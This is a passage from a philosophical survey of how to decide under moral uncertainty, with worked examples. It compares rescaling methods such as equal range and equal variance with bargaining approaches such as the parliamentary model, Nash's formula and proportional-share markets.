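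Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge such procedures by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories in which the agent has equal credence should have equal influence over her decisions. Hedden's case of total and average utilitarianism shows how influence can become unequal. If the agent matches the two theories' units in a world with a single inhabitant, she will nearly always follow the total view about population in a world of billions, even if she finds the average view much more credible. If she matches them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, she will nearly always follow the average view.

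Theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so it is hard to see how fairness could reveal how much is really at stake according to each theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept this objection and recommend rescaling only when there is no fact about how the theories compare. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on real comparisons. They also mention that an agent who knows the real comparisons might set them aside and use rescaling instead, so that theories with extreme stakes don't have too much influence.

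### Equal range and equal variance

Ted Lockhart proposed that in any choice, the best option should get the same score on every theory, and so should the worst. If we set these scores at 1 and 0, the formula is:

rescaled score of A = (c(A) − worst score) ÷ (best score − worst score)

He compared this to an election in which every ballot counts equally, however strongly the voters feel. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer to make the variance equal:

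rescaled score of A = (c(A) − mean score) ÷ standard deviation

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Subtracting the mean from a score and dividing by the standard deviation gives a z-score, which statisticians use to compare quantities that have no common unit. If a theory scores all the options equally, both formulas would divide by zero, so its scores stay as they are, and the theory cannot affect the decision.

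The two methods can disagree, as in this example.

| Option | Theory 1 (0.48) | Theory 2 (0.52) | Total under equal range | Total under equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both theories' scores already run from 0 to 1, so equalising their ranges changes nothing, and the agent should choose B or C. Theory 1 has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) ÷ 4 = 0.1875, so its standard deviation is 0.433. Theory 2 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each theory's scores by its standard deviation turns a gap of 1 into 2.31 on Theory 1 and 2 on Theory 2. A then totals 0.48 × 2.31 = 1.11 and B totals 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, so the agent should choose A. These totals omit the subtraction of the means, which changes every option's total by the same amount. Theory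 1 gets the larger gap because it favours only one option, while Theory 2 favours half of them.

### Other ways to be equal

In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, Sepielli (2013) objects that Lockhart's choice of the range is arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise the distance between the best score and the mean. Amartya Sen made a similar complaint in 1970 about the corresponding rule for people's preferences, and his alternative amounts to equalising the distance between the mean and the worst score. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors add two more methods besides variance. The table below applies all six methods to the same example, keeping Theory 2's unit fixed so that B always totals 0.52.

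| What the method makes equal | Size on Theory 1 | Size on Theory 2 | Total for A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (equal range) | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | B or C |
| Best minus mean | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.32 | B or C |
| Mean minus worst | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.96 | A |
| Standard deviation (equal variance) | 0.433 | 0.5 | 0.55 | A |
| Average distance from the median | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.96 | A |
| Average difference between two options | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | A |

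Two of these methods give unequal weight to theories that are mirror images of each other. Suppose that one theory scores 99 options at 0 and the last, a disaster, at −100. Another theory also scores 99 options at 0, but the last is a triumph at +100. The best score minus the mean is 1 on the disaster theory and 99 on the triumph theory. Equalising this difference therefore makes the disaster count 99 times as much as the triumph, and equalising the mean minus the worst score does the reverse. Neither result seems to give the theories equal say. The other four methods give the disaster and the triumph the same weight, so choosing between them requires a more precise account of what "say" is.

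### Two arguments for variance

A uniform theory, which scores all options equally, has no say. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest measuring any other theory's say by how far its scores are from the nearest uniform theory. They imagine that every theory starts out uniform with the same amount of credit, which is used up as its scores move away from uniformity.

With four options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Theory 1 is at (1, 0, 0, 0), and the nearest uniform point has the mean score, 0.25, in all four places. By Pythagoras's theorem the distance between them is √(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) = 0.87. Theory 2 is at a distance of 1 from its own nearest uniform point. In general, this distance is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options, so making the distances equal also makes the variances equal. (The article leaves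 out the multiplier, which is harmless here because it is the same for every theory.)

This result depends on using ordinary Euclidean distance. If distance is the sum of the differences between coordinates, the same argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. If it is the largest of those differences, the argument supports Lockhart's equal range. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors point out that only Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, but they concede that it is not obviously the right measure for moral theories. They suggest that people might choose differently according to mathematical taste.

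Their other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that a voter will decide an election if all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. A theory's equivalent is the effect of a tiny increase in the agent's credence in it, when we know nothing about how she divides the rest of her credence.

Suppose a theory scores one option above another by g, and the agent's credence in the theory rises by a tiny amount p. This raises the first option's overall score relative to the second's by about p × g. The verdict changes only if the first option was behind by less than that, and for tiny p the chance of this is proportional to g. If a theory's say is its chance of changing the verdict, theories have equal say when the average difference between two options is the same for each theory.

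But changing a verdict also matters more when the gap is larger. Under utilitarianism, a correct decision about a million deaths matters far more than one about a pinprick. The expected gain is the chance of changing the verdict, which is proportional to g, times the gain from changing it, which is g, so it is proportional to g². The sum of g² over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance. In the example, the gap is 1 in three of the six pairs on Theory 1 and in four on Theory 2, so the sums are 3 and 4, the same ratio as the variances, 0.1875 and 0.25.

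Gains must be measured in some unit, and the proof requires the agent to measure influence in the same units she uses to choose. Under this requirement, equal variance is the only method that gives every theory the same expected gain.

MacAskill and colleagues present versions of both arguments and call equal variance "uniquely privileged" as a way of giving incomparable theories equal say. The article is more cautious. It acknowledges that both arguments lead to other methods under other assumptions, and recommends variance because the most natural version of each argument supports it. The agreement between the arguments is weaker support for variance than it seems, because each depends on a choice that amounts to squaring differences between scores. An agent who thinks a theory's influence depends on how often it prevails can reasonably equalise the average difference instead. The forum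 post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, whose author worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that their search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense".

### Rescaling over the options at hand

So far the agent has rescaled the theories using only the options in front of her, which philosophers call a narrow method. Suppose she discovers a fifth option, E, which scores −10 on Theory 1 and 0 on Theory 2. Nobody would choose E, because D is better on Theory 1 and equally good on Theory 2. But E raises the standard deviation on Theory 1 from 0.43 to 4.12, so a gap of 1 on that theory shrinks to 0.24 after rescaling. A's total falls to 0.12 and B's rises slightly to 1.06, so the agent should now choose B, even though the original scores of A and B on both theories are unchanged.

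Equal range has the same weakness, although in this case it favoured B all along. If we reverse the credences, it favours A by 0.52 to 0.48 when there are four options. Adding E increases the range on Theory 1 to 11, so A's lead on that theory is worth only 0.05 and B wins. We should expect this given Sen's result about incomparable theories.

The result also depends on how the agent counts options. If B and C are the same act described twice, she has only three options, and each theory favours one of them. The standard deviations are then equal and B wins under equal variance, although A won when B and C counted separately. MacAskill and colleagues respond, as they did for the Borda rule, by giving each option a measure, or share of the space of options. If B and C have a third of the space between them, the agent should choose B whether she lists them separately or as one option, but she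 still has to decide how large the shares are.

It is odd for a verdict to change with the available options, and a series of such verdicts can even leave the agent worse off according to every theory. Sepielli raised this objection to equal range, and it also applies to equal variance. Suppose the agent has the same credences as before and faces two choices in turn.

| Choice | Option | Theory 1 (0.48) | Theory 2 (0.52) |
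|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | 1 | 0 |
| First | Y | 0 | 2 |
| First | Z | 0 | −10 |
| Second | X | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Y | 2 | 0 |
| Second | Z | −10 | 0 |

In the first choice, the range is 1 on Theory 1 and 12 on Theory 2. Under equal range, X gains 0.48 over Y from Theory 1 and loses 0.52 × 2/12 = 0.09 from Theory 2, so she chooses X. In the second choice, X gains 0.52 from Theory 2 and loses 0.08 from Theory 1, so she chooses X again. Her two choices are worth a total of 1 on each theory, but choosing Y both times would have been worth 2 on each. She would make the same choices under equal variance.

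When there are only two options, a narrow method considers only which one each theory ranks higher. Rescaling gives a theory the same gap between the options whether the choice is trivial or a matter of life and death on that theory. The option with more than half the agent's credence behind it therefore always wins, as under majority rule. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prove that, as a result, every narrow method can lead to a cycle, as with Jason's job applicants. Gustafsson says his argument against My Favourite Theory also defeats variance normalization, among other approaches.

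MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless tentatively prefer the narrow version. Sepielli had objected that equal range is inconsistent, because it treats a difference in value on one theory as equal to a difference on another in one choice and as larger in the next. They reply that the method is only a way of deciding what to do when theories are not comparable. Using it implies no claim about how the theories really compare, so its verdicts cannot contradict one another on that point. They give the same reply to his objection that a narrow method cannot account for some choices having higher stakes on one theory than on another.

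This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help the agent who chose X twice. Choosing Y twice would have been better on each theory's own scale, even if there is no fact about how the two scales compare.

### Rescaling over all possible options

A broad method rescales each theory once, using all the choices the agent might face. The result is MEC with a fixed exchange rate. Discovering E then changes nothing, and the agent can no longer make a series of choices that is worse on every theory than an available alternative. A broad method can also let the stakes on a theory vary from choice to choice, so that telling a lie can matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on Kantian ethics. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer the broad version for these reasons, although two of them, MacAskill and Ord, also wrote the book that tentatively favours the narrow one.

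Equal range does badly here. Suppose an agent has credence 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism on which value has an upper limit at ten billion happy lives and a lower limit at ten billion lives of agony. She has credence 0.01 in an absolutist view on which all lies are wrong and all wrong acts are about equally bad. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family of four by lying. If each life counts as 1, the lie gains 4 out of a range of 20 billion on utilitarianism, but loses nearly the whole range on the absolutist view. Under equal range, she should therefore tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

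Equal range can't rescale a theory that has no best or worst possible option. Total utilitarianism, for example, has no best option because one can always improve the world by adding another happy person. Equal variance can handle many such theories because a distribution may have no upper limit and still have a finite variance. Suppose half of all options by measure score 1, a quarter score 2, an eighth score 3 and so on. The mean and variance are both 2. But if the scores double each time, running 2, 4, 8 and so on, even the mean is infinite. Whether the method works therefore depends on how quickly the measure shrinks as the scores become more extreme.

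Equal variance also doesn't guarantee the right answer at the door. Suppose half of all options are wrong on the absolutist view. The gap between right and wrong is then 2 standard deviations. Multiplied by the agent's credence of 0.01, it counts for 0.02. On utilitarianism, saving four lives counts for 0.99 × 4 divided by the standard deviation, so under equal variance she should lie only if the standard deviation is below about 200 lives. But if one part in a trillion of the measure falls on options worth plus or minus ten billion lives, and everything else is near 0, the standard deviation is 10,000 lives and she should tell the truth.

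So the result depends largely on the measure, and somebody has to choose it. One problem with counting all conceivable options is that, on many moral views, an option's choiceworthiness depends on what else the agent could do, so an option has no single score to include. Sepielli also finds serious flaws in the version of equal range that covers all conceivable situations. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors instead weight possible choices by the agent's "fundamental prior", the credences she starts from before she has any evidence. If they used her current credences, the exchange rate would change whenever she learned something. She could then have to choose an option knowing that she would later wish she had chosen another.

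Using the fundamental prior keeps each person's exchange rate fixed, but the rates can still differ between people. If a theory only sorts options into right and wrong, and a share q of all options is wrong, the gap between right and wrong is 1/√(q(1 − q)) standard deviations.

| Share of options that are wrong | Gap between right and wrong, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 |
| 1/100 | 10 |
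| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 |

A theory that forbids only one rare kind of act thus has very little influence most of the time and a great deal when the agent could perform that act. This may be a fair way to divide influence over a lifetime. But two people who agree on every moral question and have the same credences in moral theories may still have different priors. If such acts make up a hundredth of all options on one person's prior and a millionth on the other's, the same prohibition weighs a hundred times as much for the second person. Some philosophers think rationality at least partly determines what a person's prior should be. Others think her prior is just a psychological fact about her, in which case so is the weight of the prohibition. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors don't take a side.

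They admit that a broad method is hard to use, because an agent often has very little idea where an option ranks among all possible options. They reply that their method is a criterion of what is correct under moral uncertainty, not a procedure for making decisions. The same defence applies to expected utility theory, since nobody can list every consequence of an act. MacAskill and colleagues, however, give ease of use as one of their two main reasons for preferring the narrow version. An agent who adopts the narrow version because it is easier to use has to watch for pairs of choices like the ones in which she picked X twice.

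## Can bargaining between theories do better?

Rescaling gives theories equal influence by adjusting their units. An agent could instead keep the original units, imagine a representative for each theory, and ask what the representatives would agree to. Two people can make a deal without knowing whose preferences are stronger. Someone can sell a bicycle for £10 as long as he prefers the money and the buyer prefers the bicycle. If moral compromise works the same way, the agent doesn't need to convert one theory's units into another's.

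### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested a version of this idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and she does what the parliament decides. Bostrom published a short sketch in 2009, which the forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* calls under-specified. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) supplies some of the missing rules. Delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options and agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote on each motion.

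If the option with the most votes won, delegates for a theory with credence above 0.5 would always get their way and would have no reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord therefore give each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In the earlier example, A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another. If the agent's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4, the first theory's delegates can impose A under majority voting. Under Newberry and Ord's rule, if nobody makes a deal, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and C has a 0.4 chance, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on the first theory and 0.4 × 100 = 40 on the second. B is worth 9 and 90, so both groups do better if they all agree to vote for B.

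A lottery will sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain in the false belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so the agent controls what they know. Their false belief preserves the incentive to compromise. If they find no compromise, however, the largest group gets everything, as it would under ordinary voting.

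Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has credence 0.4 in a view on which only human welfare counts, 0.3 in one that adds the welfare of vertebrates, 0.1 in one that adds all animals, and 0.2 in an absolute ban on eating pork. My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. My Favourite Option selects linguine with clams, which is permissible on views with a total credence of 0.5. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose lentil curry, because no delegate would strongly object to it. They concede that the case isn't detailed enough for a formal verdict. The ten delegates who speak for clams would have to offer the others something in return for giving up the linguine, and it is unclear what that could be.

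Newberry and Ord also observe that the other rules resemble parliaments with different procedures. My Favourite Theory gives all the power to the largest party. My Favourite Option lets delegates approve as many options as they like but bans deals. MEC has them score every option and adds up the scores. The parliament is therefore a family of rules, and choosing the best rule may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

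### Nash's formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set voting aside and apply a formula from John Nash's theory of bargaining. For two theories, the agent chooses the option, or lottery over options, that maximises

(c₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (c₂(A) − d₂)^p₂

As before, p₁ is her credence in the first theory and c₁(A) is A's choiceworthiness on it. The new term, d₁, is the first theory's score for the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the representatives failed to agree. The formula raises each theory's gain over disagreement to the power of her credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as disagreement on every theory.

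Suppose an agent has 100 units of money to divide between two causes. She has credence 0.7 in a theory that values only the first cause and 0.3 in a theory that values only the second. Each theory gives equal value to every unit its cause receives. If disagreement would leave both causes with nothing, she maximises x^0.7 × (100 − x)^0.3, where x is the amount for the first cause. The product is largest when 0.7/x = 0.3/(100 − x), so she gives 70 units to the first cause and 30 to the second.

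Multiplying all the first theory's scores by 1,000 multiplies the product by 1,000^0.7, or about 126, for every possible split, so 70 is still the best. Adding a constant to a theory's scores makes no difference either, because the constant also raises the score for disagreement and cancels out.

But suppose that, without an agreement, the first cause would still receive 40 units and the other 60 would go to waste. The disagreement point is then (40, 0), and the condition becomes 0.7/(x − 40) = 0.3/(100 − x). This makes x equal to 82, which is the guaranteed 40 plus 70% of the remaining 60. If the second cause had the guarantee instead, the first would get only 42, even though the agent finds the first theory more than twice as credible as the second. She therefore has to find a disagreement point instead of an exchange rate.

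Because the credences are exponents, the result doesn't depend on how finely she divides her theories. If she splits the first theory into two identical copies with credences of 0.4 and 0.3, the product contains x^0.4 × x^0.3, which is x^0.7 again.

Nash derived the version with equal exponents from four axioms. The solution must not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, no available alternative may be better for one party and at least as good for the rest, parties in identical positions must do equally well, and removing an option that the parties would not have chosen must not change the result. A proof like this might make a rule privileged if its axioms were secure, but the last one is open to dispute even when the parties are people, because the best result a party could hope for may reasonably affect what they will settle for. Rival solutions replace that axiom with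 other conditions. The axioms also take the disagreement point as given.

### What happens without a deal

When a union and an employer negotiate, there is usually a fact about what happens if talks fail. There is no such fact about utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the agent should simply pick whichever disagreement point makes the rule give good verdicts, and they consider several:

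- the "anti-utopia" point, which combines each theory's worst score, even if no single option is worst on all of them;
- the "random dictator" point, which is the expected result of picking a theory at random, with chances equal to the agent's credences, and following it;
- a point from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing or doing what is best apart from morality.

One of their examples shows why the details matter. Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether to count the welfare of all species or only of humans. He has four applications: cash transfers to poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, a project to eradicate a disease, and migraine research that involves injecting rats with an enormous number of random chemicals.

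| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credences are equal, so he can compare the products of the gains. Before the migraine application arrives, the worst scores are 10 and 0. Disease eradication has gains of 5 and 9 and a product of 45, while cash transfers and leaflets have products of 0, so he funds disease eradication. The migraine application lowers the first worst score to −50. Cash transfers now have gains of 60 and 10 and a product of 600, while disease eradication has gains of 65 and 9 and a product of 585, so he switches to cash transfers because of an application that nobody would fund.

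Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from the Pareto frontier, the options that no alternative beats on one theory while doing at least as well on the others. This excludes the migraine research, so Abdullah goes back to disease eradication. But an unchosen option on the frontier can still affect the result. If the cash-transfer application is withdrawn, the worst score on the first theory rises from 10 to 15, so disease eradication no longer offers any gain on that theory. Under the formula, Abdullah should then toss a coin between disease eradication and the leaflets. Nash's last axiom doesn't prevent this change, because it applies only while the disagreement point stays fixed.

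### One decision or all of them

When there are only two options and the theories disagree, the anti-utopia point always leads to a lottery in which each option's chance equals the agent's credence in the theory that favours it, however much is at stake for each theory. The stakes can matter only when there are more options, which an agent can often create by treating several decisions as one.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

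| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny's representatives bargain over both questions at once, they settle on letting two die and reducing extinction risk. She then follows each theory on the question where more is at stake according to that theory. If they bargain over each question separately, she tosses a coin for each. Each of the four combinations then has a 1/4 chance, including killing someone and giving the money to the cause that utilitarians think much less important. The expected score is 0 on both theories.

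The case of the new moral argument, which Gustafsson used against My Favourite Theory, has a similar result. An agent who applies the formula only after reading the argument goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. On each theory, her plan is worth 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.64, but always going down is worth 4. She avoids this loss only if the representatives bargain over the whole plan in advance.

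Nobody could carry out the obvious remedy, a single bargain over everything the agent will ever do, and any smaller set of decisions seems arbitrary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Newberry and Ord find the same dilemma in the parliament. Separate votes can produce a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than an available alternative, while one vote on everything is too complicated to offer any guidance. They recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to put to the parliament.

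Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a more principled answer. They propose that an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now, a view they call decisionism. Nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of her life, but Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over all four. This gives the right result for Jenny, but it makes what she should do depend on her ability to plan. Someone with the same credences who could only think about one question at a time would still toss coins. Decisionism also doesn't help if the second question comes up unexpectedly after Jenny has answered the first.

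### Extreme stakes

Because the formula ignores each theory's units, a theory cannot gain influence simply by assigning enormous values, as it can under MEC. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so MEC may require her to devote her life to them even if she has only a tiny credence that they can suffer.

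Suppose someone has credence 0.01 in a theory that favours a life spent helping insects and 0.99 in one that favours an ordinary life. An ordinary life scores 1 on the likely theory and 0 on the unlikely one, while a life spent helping insects scores 0 and 1 respectively. With the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, she should help insects with probability 0.01, and multiplying the unlikely theory's scores by a trillion doesn't change that probability.

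But the likely theory can lose its influence if disagreement would be terrible by its standards, because its representative then has so much to lose from a breakdown in talks that he will accept almost anything. Suppose disagreement scores −200 on the likely theory and 0 on the unlikely one. Moving from helping insects to an ordinary life then raises the gain on the likely theory only from 200 to 201, but reduces the gain on the unlikely theory from 1 to 0. Under the formula, Heiyau should therefore help insects for certain. In this example, that happens whenever disagreement scores below −99 on the likely theory.

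Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is more resistant to fanaticism than MEC but not immune. They are unsure whether real cases meet the conditions for fanaticism, and whether it is a fault in a rule at all.

### Bargaining or a rescaled MEC?

The closest competitor to bargaining is MEC applied to scores with equal range or equal variance, since it also doesn't need a real exchange rate. Suppose that A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, C scores 0 and 1, and B scores 0.7 on both. If the agent's credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, both the anti-utopia version of bargaining and MEC with equal range select B. At 0.8, MEC selects A, which has an expected score of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for B. Bargaining instead selects a lottery with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B, which keeps the expected score on the second theory above 0.

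Maximising the product of the gains is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of their logarithms. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so the same increase in a theory's gain counts for less when that gain is already large. The rule is therefore averse to moral risk, unlike MEC.

Bargaining may seem attractive because it can support splitting donations between causes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who can give to a charity that relieves poverty or one that helps animals, and doesn't know which matters more. Many people in his position want to divide their money. If each pound does as much good as the last, then under MEC, James should give everything to one charity, unless the two are exactly tied. Under bargaining from the anti-utopia point, he can divide the money in proportion to his credences.

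However, the formula uses each theory's expected score, so if James's credences are equal, he may give half his money to each charity or, equally well, toss a coin and give everything to the winner. Most people who want to divide their money wouldn't be as happy with the coin, so the rule doesn't account for their reason for dividing it.

The rule also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options can't be better than both. Bargaining can rank such a lottery above both, as James's case shows. We should expect some violation of this kind because, by Harsanyi's theorem, an agent who satisfies the axioms and respects unanimity among her theories must rank options by a weighted sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat the violation as an objection in itself, but it does prove that bargaining isn't equivalent to a version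 of MEC.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of MEC, because of the coin and the problem of small worlds. They thought fanaticism was the most plausible reason to disagree with them. In the 2024 journal version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they were more neutral, concluding that bargaining was neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to MEC.

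Neutrality seems reasonable, partly because the problem of small worlds also affects some versions of MEC. If Jenny rescales the theories separately for each question, her equal credences produce two ties, and the compromise appears only when she combines the questions. Rescaling over all possible options avoids this but requires a measure over those options, which may be harder to justify than a disagreement point. The choice between MEC and bargaining also depends on how bad fanaticism is compared with indifference between a compromise and a gamble, and neither approach settles that.

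### Dividing the agent's resources

Some philosophers fix the disagreement point by giving each theory a share of what the agent owns. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), Plant explores "internal bargaining", in which representatives of the theories receive the agent's resources in proportion to her credences and then negotiate. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* similarly treats the representatives as property owners in a market. If the representatives can't agree, each spends their own share as they like.

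Lloyd's main example is a banker who wants to give away most of her earnings. She has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Neither theory's representative would gain from a trade, so she gives 60% to health and 40% to the climate. If, on each theory, a dollar does five times as much good in the preferred cause, and we treat the theories' units as equal, the expected choiceworthiness of giving h% to health is 260 + 0.8h. This is highest when h is 100, so under MEC she should give everything to health.

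Nash's formula with the random dictator or anti-utopia point also gives 60% if both theories are neutral about risk, but often gives a different share if they are not. Suppose the health theory is averse to risk and values a share of h% at √(h/100). Lloyd shows that under the random dictator point, the share for health falls to about half. Its representative would accept as little as 36% for certain rather than a 60% chance of everything, since √0.36 = 0.6, which weakens its bargaining position. Under the anti-utopia point, the share falls to about 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should cost its favoured charities money. Owners who already have their shares do not face the random dictator lottery.

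The owners do trade when both can benefit. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who call their version Moral Marketplace Theory, describe a donor with equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people harms them terribly. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions she gives to each, her theories value the result as follows:

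- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without an agreement, the representatives give half the money to fertility treatment and half to contraception. The effects cancel, so the result is worth 0 on both theories. If both fund bed nets, the result is worth 3 on each. Nash's formula selects this agreement when the divided donation is the disagreement point. The exponents are equal because her credences have already determined each representative's share of the money. If her credences were 0.6 and 0.4, the divided donation would be worth 2 and −2, and the utilitarian representative could demand more. The formula would then give about 12% to fertility treatment and the rest to bed nets.

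The representatives can also trade different kinds of resources. In another of Lloyd's cases, Kathleen has to choose a career as well as a charity. A representative who thinks the world needs more climate researchers might give up their share of her money in return for more of her working hours. Kathleen would then do more climate research and donate to health charities.

Nash's formula assumes that every theory ranks gambles by expected value, but many moral theories don't. Lloyd therefore uses a different solution for trades, so that the approach also covers theories that give extra weight to the worst possible outcome.

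### Choices that can't be divided

Some choices can't be divided among theories, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The winner decides what to do, but the representatives can make agreements before the draw.

In one of their examples, 10 giraffes are trapped in mine shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B, and both shafts are about to flood. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it, but those in the other drown. The agent thinks it equally likely that all animals have the same moral status, as Peter Singer holds, or that a canary's life counts for a quarter as much as a giraffe's, on a version of Shelly Kagan's view.

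| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks in proportion to her credences would kill every animal. Without an agreement, the lottery is equally likely to block A or B, which is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so the representatives agree before the draw to block neither.

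But often there is nothing to agree on. Suppose an agent has credence 0.1 that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 0.9 that doing so would violate his rights. The lottery then gives her a 10% chance of having to push him. Among Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, one finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. Their alternative is for the agent to do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, which here is not pushing.

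The alternative avoids the gamble but brings back the faults of earlier rules. When there are only two options and the theories disagree, it selects the option backed by more than half of the agent's credence. The diner with credence 0.49 that animals have moral standing would again order the steak, however serious the possible wrong. In the case of the new moral argument, an agent who decides only after reading the argument would go up every time, as she would under My Favourite Theory.

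### Objections to proportional shares

People who divide their money in proportion to their credences may do so out of habit rather than on principle. Lloyd mentions research on investors who spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered, so that their split between bonds and shares depends on how many funds of each kind are available. Offered four bond funds and one share fund, for example, they put four-fifths into bonds. Lloyd answers that the intuition in favour of dividing donations survives reflection much better, and that a response that is irrational under factual uncertainty may be rational under moral uncertainty.

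Supporters of MEC can point out that, on the five-to-one figures, the banker's donation is worth 308 if she divides it and 340 if she gives everything to health. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that such totals presuppose a common scale, and that the agent should look for a good compromise between theories instead of a good bet. This reply is weaker when the theories clearly share a unit, as two views about animal welfare might.

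Proportional shares also don't reflect how much is at stake in a particular donation on each theory. Suppose that, on the theory that favours health charities, they are only 1% better than climate charities, while on the other theory the climate is five times as important. The banker still gives 60% to health unless the representatives can trade this decision for another. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that a theory should have priority in the choices that are most important on that theory, so the fairness of the shares depends on how many decisions the representatives can bargain over.

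The market model makes it hard to explain why an agent should spend anything on moral inquiry, because each representative is certain that their own theory is true. Lloyd modifies the model to allow for the value of moral information.

A final difficulty concerns theories that permit more than one option. George has saved several thousand dollars for a car and could give the money to a malaria charity instead. He is fairly confident in common-sense morality, which permits either, but has a credence of 0.1 in Singer's view that keeping the money would be seriously wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues let him give away a tenth of his savings and spend the rest on himself, because the common-sense representative has no reason to agree to anything more. They regard this as an advantage, since many other rules would require him to give everything away. But giving everything is no worse on common-sense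 morality and better on Singer's view, and the risotto compared with the foie gras in the same way on Jane's two views. If a conscientious Jane has to order the risotto, it is hard to see why George may buy the car.

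## What if some theories only rank and others measure?

Each rule so far suits theories that all supply the same kind of information. MEC and Nash's formula need scores, while the Borda rule needs only rankings. But an agent may have credence in some theories that give scores and others that only rank. Suppose she has three options and credence in three theories. Theories 1 and 2 measure choiceworthiness in the same unit, and Theory 3 only ranks the options.

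| Option | Theory 1 (0.3) | Theory 2 (0.3) | Theory 3 (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | third |
| B | 1 | 1 | first |
| C | 0 | 2 | second |

In Carr's hard problem, option A is much better than option B on Theory 1, slightly worse on Theory 2, and worse by no particular amount on Theory 3, which only ranks the options. The agent can't average the three theories, but if she uses only their rankings, she ignores how much better A is on Theory 1.

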